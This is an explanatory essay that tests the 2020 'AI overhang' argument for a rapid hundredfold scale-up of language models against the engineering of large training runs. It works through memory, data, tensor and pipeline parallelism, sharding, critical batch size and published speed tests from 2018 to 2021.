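# Engineering obstacles to very large training runs, 2020–2022, as evidence against a rapid scale-up of AI

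## The 2020 claim of a rapid scale-up, and how a large model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It performs many layers of simple arithmetic, and the results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters in a training run, a long computation spread over hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's V100 or Google's TPU. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type. Some writers on AI safety concluded that the money and chips for a model about 100 times larger already existed, and that a sudden jump in what AI could do might be only months away. Between 2020 and 2022, the teams that trained models of 100 billion parameters or more had trouble with software, links between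 chips, failing hardware and unstable training. These problems are evidence about whether the jump was as easy as those writers supposed.

### Jones's argument

In July 2020 the researcher Andy Jones posted a short, widely shared version of the argument, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. He defined an overhang as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody finally tries, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) had used the term in a narrower sense, to mean having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software for one. Jones was thinking about training, but in both senses the resources for a much stronger system exist and nobody has yet used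 them for that.

Jones thought the world was already in an overhang. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". He argued mostly by comparing budgets. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5m in computing, and he guessed at another $10m in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20bn a year on research and development and another $20bn on capital equipment. Given these budgets, he found it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1bn on a bigger GPT. A run 100 times larger would need $500m of computing at GPT-3's price, so $1bn left some room for error.

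Jones also thought the price could fall. The $5m figure assumes V100s that cost $10,000 each, perform 30 trillion operations per second and last a year. That is about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day. An RTX 2080 Ti, an Nvidia gaming card, cost about $1,000 and could in theory reach 125 trillion operations per second, which brings the price down to $25 per petaflop/s-day. Jones's first engineering caveat was that he strongly suspected other bottlenecks, which he did not name, kept anyone from reaching that efficiency, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. He kept the $25 figure as a lower bound on the price.

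He also had a more specific worry, that linking 500 V100s is one challenge and linking 500,000 is "another entirely". (That is a thousandfold increase, the top of the range he had in mind; a hundredfold increase would mean 50,000.) He admitted that he did not know enough about distributed training to say whether the worry was sensible or dumb. He guessed that researchers could design algorithms to get around the problem, though validating them might take longer than months. He also cautioned that several companies attempting a hundredfold scale-up at once could exhaust the supply of chips, and that manufacturers would struggle to raise production within months. By his estimate GPT-3 had used about 500 GPU-years, the work of 500 chips for a year, and those chips came to about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter.

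Jones also considered whether training text might run out, whether models could handle longer passages, and whether competition would take away the profits. None of these concerns changed his overall view.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued along the same lines in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He wrote that models with trillions of parameters were well within existing budgets and would take "merely thousands of GPUs" and perhaps $10m to $100m. In his view, the other laboratories had the hardware and the people but lacked the conviction to use them. He granted, however, that one should never underestimate "the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes" to repeat such a result. A reader who commented on Jones's post raised the same doubt, asking whether technical problems might rule out large jumps, so that engineers learn how to train a trillion-parameter model only after training one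 with 100 billion.

### Capacity, usability and speed

The 2020 claim combines three assertions: that enough money and chips existed for a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's, that engineers could make all those chips train one model, and that they could do so within months. An engineering problem may seriously weaken one of these assertions while barely affecting the others.

An engineering obstacle is evidence against capacity only if it kept buyers from getting the chips or raised the cost beyond what a large company could pay. A modest increase in cost is weak evidence. If clumsy software wasted half the hardware, the hundredfold run would cost $1bn instead of $500m, and Jones had already called $1bn affordable. A tenfold increase would matter more, since $5bn is a quarter of what one of his three companies spent on research and development in a year.

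Usability is harder to refute, because doing so takes an obstacle that would have stopped a very large run with the methods of the time, or slowed it so much that nobody would have bothered to finish. Losing a tenth of the time to broken machines makes a model more expensive, but a team whose model stops learning halfway through, and which cannot find out why, ends up with nothing. Even a real limit on the number of chips that can work together might be avoidable. One commenter on Jones's post suggested training the smaller network 100 times and combining the answers, a method called ensembling, which uses the chips without linking them all. He conceded that this might work less well than one network of the full size. Ensembling also gives up what alarmed Jones, whose forecast rested on what single models gain as they grow.

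Almost any delay counts against a rapid scale-up, whether the cause is unwritten software, an untested algorithm or a queue for chips. In a later comment, where he also called his post "shrill", Jones put the upper limit of "months" at 18, which runs out in January 2022. His caveats about networking and chip supply were that people would solve both problems, but perhaps not quickly.

How long an obstacle lasts therefore matters as much as how much it costs. A problem that takes a year to solve contradicts a forecast of a scale-up within months, but it leaves the overhang in place. It could even make the eventual jump larger if companies keep buying chips while their engineers are stuck. A lasting problem would undermine the idea of a sudden jump. So would one that is solved gradually, with each increase in size bringing new faults that engineers can find only by training at that size. Developers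 would then have to train models at the sizes in between, which would give everyone else warning.

### One step of training

Whether thousands of chips can train one model depends on how closely they have to work together. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022), a guide by Lilian Weng and Greg Brockman, describes training as making a cluster of GPUs perform "a single synchronized calculation". This calculation repeats one step many thousands of times.

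Each step begins with a batch, a set of training passages that the model processes together. The passages consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a full batch of 3.2 million tokens. That is roughly 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens each.

In the forward pass the passages go through the layers in order. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each one combines the numbers it receives with its own parameters and passes the results on. At the end the model gives, for every position in the text, a probability for each token that might come next. The training error, or loss, measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

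loss = −average of log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. These values, averaged over the batch, form the gradient, which for GPT-3 is a list of 175 billion numbers, one for each parameter.

An optimizer then uses the gradient to change the parameters. Brown and colleagues used one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. If g is the gradient for a parameter θ, the core of the update with GPT-3's settings (leaving out a correction for the earliest steps) is

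m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + 10⁻⁸)

Each parameter moves against its recent average gradient, and dividing by √v limits the size of the move when gradients are large. The learning rate η sets the general scale of the moves. For GPT-3 it rose from zero to a peak of 0.00006 over the first 375 million tokens, then fell gradually to a tenth of that. OpenAI also clipped the gradient, scaling it down to a length of 1 whenever its overall length exceeded 1, so that one unusual batch could not change the parameters too much. Even with these precautions, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, which engineers call a loss spike, and if it never comes back down, the run has diverged.

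Once the parameters are updated, the model processes the next batch. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take about 94,000 steps at 3.2 million tokens a batch. The actual number was higher because the batch size started at 32,000 tokens and grew to 3.2 million over the first few billion tokens of training.

The steps have to happen in order, since each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Extra chips can therefore help only by sharing the work within a step. In the standard, synchronous method, every chip waits until all the chips have exchanged their results before starting the next step. Engineers have tried letting chips run ahead, but the model then learns less from the same data, and according to OpenAI's guide, people generally stick with the synchronous method in practice. Accelerators usually sit eight to a server, or host, and the links between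 them, called the interconnect, are faster within a host than between hosts. A company may own plenty of accelerators in scattered data centres and still have no machine that can train one very large model synchronously.

Working in sequence also makes a run fragile, because without saved copies a crash at step 50,000 would destroy all the work since step one. Teams therefore save a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. After a crash they restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the steps since then. If the model itself has deteriorated, they may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and lose more work. In his blog post *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (2024), Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the training software PyTorch, listed recovering from failures as part of the job, along with fitting the model onto the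 chips and moving data between them quickly.

### GPT-3 as the yardstick

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Brown and colleagues estimated it with a simple rule. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to six. For GPT-3 that gives

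6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The rule ignores one component of the network, attention, which typically adds less than 10%. A run 100 times larger would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, the largest run listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), that of Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about eight times GPT-3's total.

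Converting a number of operations into chips and dollars requires assuming how fast the chips actually run, and in 2020 those assumptions differed widely. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, assumed 28 trillion operations per second from a V100. GPT-3 would then need 355 GPU-years and cost $4.6m at Lambda's rental price, close to the figure that Jones used. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of training, assumed the theoretical peak of the fastest V100, 130 trillion operations per second. That gives 310 chips for 90 days, or about 77 GPU-years. Both estimates start from the same number of operations, so the assumed speed accounts for the whole difference.

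Li used the lower figure because the V100 owes its high peak to special circuits for multiplying matrices, and he did not expect real programs to get the full benefit of them. The share of the theoretical peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. Jones's $25 per petaflop/s-day is based on 100% utilisation, but even small jobs fall well short of that. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, measured a model with 0.21 billion parameters on eight chips. Nvidia's P100 ran at 6.7 trillion operations per second out of a possible 19, about 35%, and Google's TPU v2 reached 28.8 out of 46, about 63%. The model was some 800 times smaller than GPT-3, and the runs involved hardly any networking.

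The $5m also covers only a single successful run. Another commenter on Jones's post objected that researchers normally train a model many times to find good settings. The reply was that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full GPT-3 only once, relying on smooth trends measured in smaller models. Brown and colleagues report that a bug left some test material in the training text and that they could not afford to retrain the model. If a second run was too expensive at $5m, a project 100 times larger would have had strong reason to get its run right the first time.

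Jones's figure of 500 chips also needs correcting, because it spreads the work evenly over a year, and OpenAI did not have to train that slowly. Its cluster contained 10,000 V100s, according to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy. At Li's speed, the whole cluster would have finished GPT-3 in about 13 days. Brown and colleagues write that they used only part of a cluster supplied by Microsoft, so it is uncertain how many chips trained the model at once. The number may well have been in the thousands, in which case OpenAI had already partly overcome the networking problem that Jones started from.

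## Calculations: dividing one model among thousands of chips

A model the size of GPT-3 does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers have to divide it among chips that exchange data at every step. Engineers can work out on paper how many chips a model needs, how much data each chip must send, and how long the sending takes over links of a given speed. These calculations bear on Jones's worry about linking 500,000 chips, because they show roughly where the links would begin to slow the chips down.

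### Memory and time

A chip has to store much more than the parameters during training. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on saving memory, counted 16 bytes for each parameter. The parameter itself takes two bytes and its gradient another two. Adam then needs a more precise copy of the parameter and its two running averages, at four bytes each. For GPT-3 that comes to

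16 bytes × 175 billion = 2.8 terabytes

An A100 has up to 80 GB of memory and a V100 up to 32 GB, so the model fills at least 35 A100s or 88 V100s. In practice it needs more, because the chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Engineers usually store only some of them and recompute the rest, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Even with recomputation, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that the activations of a 100-billion-parameter model take up around 60 GB for a batch of 32 passages.

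Training a model in a reasonable time takes far more chips than fitting it in memory does. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that a single V100 would need about 288 years to train GPT-3. (Li's figure of 355 years was for the same chip, but he assumed it would run more slowly.) To finish in a month, a company would need about 3,500 V100s, even if the chips lost no speed by working together.

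### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, which splits it by training examples. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same update. In this exchange, called an all-reduce, each chip usually adds up one portion of the gradient from all the copies, then sends the total to the others. With N copies, each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which stays close to twice its size however large N gets.

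Data parallelism needs only one such exchange per step, but it could not have trained GPT-3 by itself. Every copy of the model has to fit in one chip's memory, and Rajbhandari and colleagues found that 32 GB chips run out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. The batch also has to contain at least one passage for each copy. Narayanan and colleagues put the number of GPUs that trained GPT-3 at roughly 10,000, but its full batch held only 1,536 passages, so most of those GPUs would have been idle even with unlimited memory.

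Tensor parallelism divides each layer into slices. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, worked out a way to do this with little communication. About two thirds of a layer's parameters sit in two large matrices, A and B, which the layer applies to its input X in turn:

Y = f(XA), then Z = YB

Here f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. With two chips, each takes half the columns of A and computes half of Y. Those numbers are complete, so the chip can apply f to them immediately. If A were split by rows instead, each chip would hold only part of every sum, and the parts would have to be added before applying f, since f(a + b) is not f(a) + f(b). Each chip then multiplies its half of Y by the matching rows of B, and an all-reduce adds the two results to give Z. The rest of the layer, attention, consists of separate units called heads, which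 can be divided among the chips.

The method takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. If a microbatch of b passages, each s tokens long, goes through a layer that represents every token by h numbers, and t chips share the layer, then each chip sends

8 × b × s × h × (t − 1)/t numbers per layer

Tensor parallelism needs very fast links because the next layer cannot start until the sums arrive, so engineers normally keep it within a host. Rajbhandari and colleagues tried it across two V100 hosts, with link speeds of 300 GB/s inside each host and 12.5 GB/s between them. Their 40-billion-parameter model ran at less than 5% of the chips' peak speed.

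Pipeline parallelism assigns groups of layers, called stages, to different chips. Each chip passes its output to the chip with the next stage, and the gradients follow the same path in reverse. Only b × s × h numbers cross each boundary in each direction, so slower links between hosts can handle the traffic. However, a pipeline cannot have more stages than the model has layers, and its chips spend part of each step waiting.

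Narayanan and colleagues combined all three methods. They split the model among the eight chips of each host with tensor parallelism, and across hosts with pipeline parallelism, until one copy fitted in memory. They then used data parallelism to add more copies.

### The pipeline bubble

If a whole batch went through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage would be busy at a time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the stages. Suppose there are p stages and m microbatches, and a stage needs time τ for the forward and backward passes of one microbatch. The last stage waits at the start of the step until the first microbatch has come through the p − 1 stages before it, and the first stage waits at the end for the last gradients to come back through the same number of stages. Stages in the middle wait a little at both ends. Every stage works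 for m × τ and stands idle for (p − 1) × τ, so the idle time, or pipeline bubble, as a fraction of the working time is

bubble = (p − 1)/m

The chips are idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of each step, where p is the number of pipeline stages and m is the number of microbatches. With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, that is 15/31 of the step, or 48%. The idle share falls to 15/143, or about 10%, with 128 microbatches.

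The earliest schedule ran every forward pass before the first backward pass, so chips had to store activations for all the microbatches, and adding microbatches required more memory. Narayanan and colleagues used a schedule that alternates forward and backward passes, so a chip never holds activations for more than p microbatches.

They also reduced the bubble by interleaving. In a 16-stage pipeline, each stage holds six of GPT-3's 96 layers. The first stage could take layers 1–2, 33–34 and 65–66 instead of layers 1–6. Each microbatch then goes through the pipeline three times, but spends a third as long at each stage per pass, so the pipeline fills and empties in a third of the time. With v groups of layers per stage, the bubble shrinks to (p − 1)/(v × m). For 16 stages, 16 microbatches and three groups, the idle share of the step falls from 48% to 24%.

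This multiplies the traffic between stages by v, but for GPT-3 sending would still take much less time than computing. A host with eight A100s would need about 40 milliseconds to run one passage forward through a stage, and about 2 milliseconds to send the 50 MB output through one network card. With three groups, sending would take 6 milliseconds. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the sending time by having each of the eight chips send an eighth of the output through its own card.

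### Sharding

Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed ZeRO, a different solution to the memory problem. It keeps data parallelism but stops every chip from storing the same 16 bytes per parameter. With N chips, each can store 1/N of the optimizer's numbers, which reduces the memory needed on each chip to 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter. Dividing the gradients as well reduces it to 2 + 14/N bytes, and dividing the parameters too reduces it to 16/N. For GPT-3 on 1,024 chips, these come to 702 GB, 352 GB and 2.7 GB per chip. Only the last fits on a chip, unless engineers combine ZeRO with slices or stages.

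In full sharding, each chip fetches the rest of a layer's parameters from the other chips just before it needs them, runs its own passages through the layer, and discards the parameters it fetched. It fetches them again for the backward pass. The chips then add up their gradients, and each keeps the sums for its own share of the parameters. Many engineers call the method fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP, after an implementation that, according to *OSDP* (2022), began in the FairScale library and later became part of PyTorch.

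Ordinary data parallelism moves the equivalent of two full sets of parameters per step, and full sharding moves three, which is 50% more. The increase is larger if a chip processes several microbatches per step, because the chips fetch every parameter again for each microbatch (*Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, 2026). *TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on a PyTorch training system, describes full sharding as often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, engineers add tensor parallelism, and above roughly 4,000 GPUs they also add a pipeline.

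Sharding supports part of the 2020 claim. Nine months before Jones's post, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would fit on 1,024 V100s, using about 16 GB of memory on each. They expected training on such a cluster to take more than a year, and named the lack of computing power as the remaining obstacle. By May 2020, their software could divide the optimizer's numbers and the gradients among chips, but not the parameters, which the calculation also assumed would be divided.

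### From 1,000 chips to 100,000

A worked example shows how much traffic each method creates. Take 1,024 A100s that hold 16 copies of a GPT-3-sized model, with 64 chips per copy: eight slices within each host and eight stages across hosts. A batch of 2 million tokens contains about 977 passages, or 61 for each copy. The arithmetic comes to

6 × 175 billion × 2 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Narayanan and colleagues reached 140 trillion FLOP per second per chip with a model of this size. At that speed the step takes 14.6 seconds, or 19.5 seconds if the chips recompute their activations. The paper's reported speeds include the recomputation, so the longer time is the right one for comparison. At 19.5 seconds each, the 150,000 steps needed to process GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 34 days, which matches the paper's estimate.

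An A100 can send about 300 GB/s to other chips in its host. Each chip also has one network card, which sends 25 GB/s to other hosts. The traffic figures below assume that every number takes two bytes.

| Method | What the chips exchange | Sent per chip and step | Time at 300 GB/s | Time at 25 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial sums in every layer | 258 GB | 0.9 s | 10.3 s |
| Pipeline | Outputs and gradients at stage boundaries | 6 GB | 0.02 s | 0.25 s |
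| Data | Gradients, once per step | 10 GB | 0.03 s | 0.4 s |
| Full sharding, replacing all three | Parameters twice, gradients once | 1,050 GB | 3.5 s | 42 s |

Averaging the gradients between hosts takes less than half a second, or less than one second with four-byte gradients, and part of it can happen during the backward pass. Tensor parallelism over the slow links would lengthen the step by more than two thirds. With full sharding, the exchange would take 42 seconds if the software had every chip fetch everything through its own card, but about 5 seconds if the eight chips of a host each fetched a different eighth and shared it over the fast links.

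Suppose a company uses 100 times as many chips to finish the same model sooner, with the same batch. The 102,400 chips form 1,600 copies, but there are only 977 passages, so more than 600 copies have no work. Even if the work could be spread evenly, each step would need only 0.15 to 0.2 seconds of computing, while averaging the gradients would take more than 0.4 seconds, so most of the added chips would be wasted.

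The hundredfold run that Jones imagined would strain the links less, because the model grows along with the number of chips. If each of the 16 copies has 100 times the parameters and 100 times the chips, each chip still holds the same number of parameters, does the same amount of arithmetic and exchanges the same number of gradients. Keeping the much larger pipeline busy is harder and requires a larger batch.

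### Why the batch cannot grow without limit

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but only up to a point. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained the limit in terms of noise. The gradient from a handful of examples is mostly noise, and averaging over more examples cancels some of it, so the optimizer can safely take a larger step. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient itself, two different batches would give nearly the same answer, and doubling the batch doubles the computing for almost no benefit. The changeover comes at roughly

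B_noise = (variance of the gradient between examples) / (squared length of the true gradient)

where the variance is summed over all parameters. With a batch of B examples, the best improvement in the loss from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Over a whole run, the formula leads to a trade-off between the number of steps, which limits how quickly the run can finish, and the number of examples, which determines the computing bill:

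steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + B/B_crit)

B_crit is the critical batch size, which should be close to the average of B_noise over the run. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times that size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum examples, so the company pays 5.5 times as much to cut the number of steps by 45%.

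The derivation assumes a well-chosen learning rate and considers only a single training step, but it held up reasonably well in tests. McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes from 20 examples, for a small image model, to more than 10 million, for an agent that played the video game Dota 2, and predictions based on the noise were accurate to within about a factor of ten. Their only language model was small and of an older type, so applying the result to GPT-3 is an extrapolation. They also found that the critical batch size grows as the loss falls, often tenfold or more during a run, and that it depends little on the number of parameters at a given loss. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to start training GPT-3 with small batches and enlarge them.

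Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, tested language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical size more strictly, as the batch at which training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. It grew with the amount of training data and barely changed with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula for D tokens of data:

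critical batch = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.7 million, above the 3.2 million that OpenAI used. The formula may overestimate the limit for long runs. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill and colleagues measured the limit directly by restarting runs from a checkpoint with different batch sizes. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), they found that the critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off.

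### The batch for a hundredfold run

The pipeline formula shows how much this limit matters. If n chips form d copies, each with p stages of t slices, then n = p × t × d. A batch of B passages gives each copy m = B/d microbatches of one passage each. Together these give

m/p = B × t/n

and the idle share of each step is about 1/(1 + m/p). It makes no difference how engineers split the chips between stages and copies. Narayanan and colleagues' plan for a trillion-parameter model had 3,072 chips, eight slices and 3,072 passages, so m/p was 8 and the idle share, before interleaving, 11%.

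At the speed assumed above, a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would need about 39,000 A100s to finish in three months. To keep the idle share at 11% with eight slices, the batch would have to contain 39,000 passages, or 80 million tokens, which is 14 times the critical size for GPT-3's amount of data. With a batch of the critical size, 5.7 million tokens, the chips would be idle 64% of the time. The run would take about seven months instead of three and cost about two and a half times as much, or roughly $1.2bn instead of Jones's $500m.

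The outcome improves if the data grows as well, as it later did in practice. A model ten times as large as GPT-3, trained on ten times as much text, also takes 100 times the computing. Its critical batch would be about 17 million tokens, giving an idle share of 37%, or 23% if each stage has two interleaved groups of layers. Larger models also tend to have wider layers, which makes communication easier. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, reports that doubling the width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so each operation needs half the bandwidth. The same holds for tensor parallelism, so engineers could spread very wide layers over more than eight chips.

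By these estimates, a hundredfold run in 2020 would have been wasteful but possible. The waste matters more for the forecast of "months" than for the budget, since seven months of computing would have taken much of the 18 months Jones allowed.

### Where the links become a barrier

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month run could grow before communication slowed it down. Their program tries every way of dividing a model among a given number of chips and picks the fastest. They set the limit where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

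Their reasoning treats a matrix multiplication as a block whose length and width are the dimensions of the layer and whose height is the batch size. The arithmetic a chip does grows with the volume of its block, but the data it has to exchange grows with the area of the faces. When engineers cut the work into smaller blocks for more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it sends, and eventually it spends its time waiting for data.

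For ordinary models, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ with A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ with H100s, Nvidia's next generation. The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because arithmetic speed rose more than the speed of the links between hosts. The hundredfold run, at 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about a hundredth of the V100 limit and a thousandth of the A100 limit. This is the strongest calculated evidence that the links did not rule out what Jones described.

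However, engineers in 2020 could not have divided the work as efficiently as this model does. The model allows a pipeline schedule from 2024 that fills idle time by postponing part of the backward pass and needs only about twice as many microbatches as stages. It also allows engineers to cut the batch into pieces of a few hundred tokens, much shorter than one of GPT-3's passages.

Beyond the bandwidth limit, delay sets a harder one. Every exchange and every small multiplication takes a few microseconds, no matter how many chips a company buys. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication with its exchange. A model of 100 layers needs at least 400 of these in sequence per step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run could fit about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens a step, the model could read 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens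 per parameter, that is enough for 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a limit that adding chips could not raise.

All these limits depend heavily on batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the run's total compute. With the faster growth reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek, roughly the cube root, the H100 limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Because one uncertain exponent can move the limit by five orders of magnitude, the calculation is a poor guide to exactly where the barrier lies, but even the cautious estimate leaves ample room for a hundredfold run.

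The calculations also assume that every chip and link runs at a constant speed, but in real clusters they often don't. *TRANSIT* (2026) reports a test on 64 H100s in 16 hosts, in which engineers cut one host's network speed from 400 to 100 gigabits per second. The network's average speed fell by less than 5%, but the whole job slowed by half because all the other hosts had to wait. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) likewise attributes poor scaling to slow machines and congested links as well as to limited bandwidth. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that, when the Apertus models were trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, delays from many small exchanges held back large jobs even where the links had bandwidth to spare. The engineers recovered speed by merging the exchanges into fewer, larger ones.

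Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left hardware failures out of their model. They considered failures in clusters of a million GPUs "nontrivial but likely manageable", a judgement that only experience with real runs could test.

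## Speed tests of parallel training software

The calculations don't show whether anyone had software that came close to them. Engineers test this by training a model for a few steps, timing each step, and calculating the utilisation. Several teams published such tests between 2018 and 2021. The dates matter as much as the speeds, because Jones's 18 months ended in January 2022.

### Tests before GPT-3

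In *GPipe* (2018), Huang, Cheng and colleagues tested the earliest pipeline schedule on a transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 belongs to. Training ran 3.5 times as fast on eight of Google's TPUs as on two when they split the batch into 32 microbatches, but only 1.3 times as fast with the batch in one piece. On Nvidia P100s without fast links, it still ran 3.3 times as fast on eight chips as on two, because a pipeline sends so little data between chips. They also fitted a transformer with 83.9 billion parameters into the memory of 128 TPUs, although the largest one they trained had 6 billion.

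Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia tested tensor parallelism in 2019 on up to 512 V100s in 32 servers. The links carried 300 GB/s between chips in a server and 100 GB/s between servers. Their largest model had 8.3 billion parameters. They split each copy of it across eight chips and ran 64 copies, and the whole cluster reached 15.1 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). For comparison, they ran a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a single V100, which reached 39 trillion operations per second, or 30% of its peak. Each of the 512 chips ran at about three quarters of that speed, or about 23% of its peak. Most of the loss came from splitting the model. With one copy on eight chips, each chip ran at 77% of the single chip's speed, and adding the other 63 copies lowered this by only a few points.

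That works out at 29.5 trillion operations per second for each chip, very close to what Jones assumed for a V100 when he estimated that GPT-3's computing cost $5m. His $500m estimate for the hundredfold run therefore required no better software than Nvidia had in 2019, as long as the speed per chip did not fall when 100 times as many chips were used.

Shoeybi and colleagues also trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model in full. At the speed they report, its 300,000 steps would have taken about nine days. The run used about a fortieth of the computing used to train GPT-3. They expected models above 16 billion parameters to need a pipeline in addition to the slices.

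Rajbhandari and colleagues tested sharding the same year. Without cutting the model into slices or stages, they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, each running at more than 40 trillion operations per second, about 31% of a V100's peak. When they moved a 60-billion-parameter model from 64 GPUs to 400, total speed rose by a larger factor than the number of GPUs. Sharding over more GPUs left more free memory on each one, so each could process more passages at a time. The speedup therefore reflects the memory limits of the 64-GPU setup as much as how well the 400 GPUs worked together.

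When Jones posted his argument, the largest of these published tests used 512 chips. OpenAI's software for GPT-3 had probably run on more, but OpenAI kept it private.

### A trillion parameters on 3,072 chips

In April 2021, nine months after Jones's post, Narayanan and colleagues published a much larger test of the combined methods. They ran a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 A100s in Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer. They split each copy of the model into 64 stages across hosts, and each stage into eight slices within a host. Six copies shared a batch of 3,072 passages. Each chip reached 163 trillion operations per second, 52% of its peak, and the cluster reached 502 quadrillion. They estimated that training on 450 billion tokens at that speed would take 84 days.

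This was the largest of ten models in the test. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters on 32 chips, reached only 44% utilisation. At least in this range, utilisation rose as models grew and used more chips. Larger models multiply larger matrices, which the chips process more efficiently, and the share of time spent on communication hardly grew.

However, the 52% utilisation figure includes repeated forward passes, which training does not require. Without them, utilisation was about 39%. The 84-day run would have done about nine times as much useful arithmetic as GPT-3's training run. A run with 100 times as much as GPT-3's would have occupied the same 3,072 chips for more than two and a half years.

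Earlier attempts at a trillion parameters were much less practical. Narayanan and colleagues compare their result with that of DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library that had already combined slices, stages and copies on V100s. DeepSpeed had reached 36% of peak and 37.6 petaFLOP/s in total. At that speed, the same training would take about 40 months. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), which extends sharding by moving parameters out to ordinary solid-state drives, reports running a trillion-parameter model on just 64 GPUs, at 2.8 petaFLOP/s. This is an impressive feat of storage, but training on 450 billion tokens at that speed would take three or four decades.

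### What a poor setup costs

Narayanan and colleagues also compared their combination with full sharding, for a model of GPT-3's size and a fixed batch of 1,536 passages. They estimated the time to train on 300 billion tokens:

| A100s | Full sharding alone | Slices, stages and copies |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With 384 chips, the two methods are nearly equal. With 768, the combined method is 70% faster, as it is for a 530-billion-parameter model on 1,120 chips. The last doubling of chips makes full sharding no faster. Each chip has half as many passages to process but just as many parameters to fetch, so it spends the time it saves waiting for data.

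This is the clearest measured case of the problem Jones worried about, in which a company doubles its chips and its model finishes training no sooner. Engineers could have avoided it with methods available at the time. Narayanan and colleagues note that sharding might scale better when combined with tensor parallelism, but they did not test the combination.

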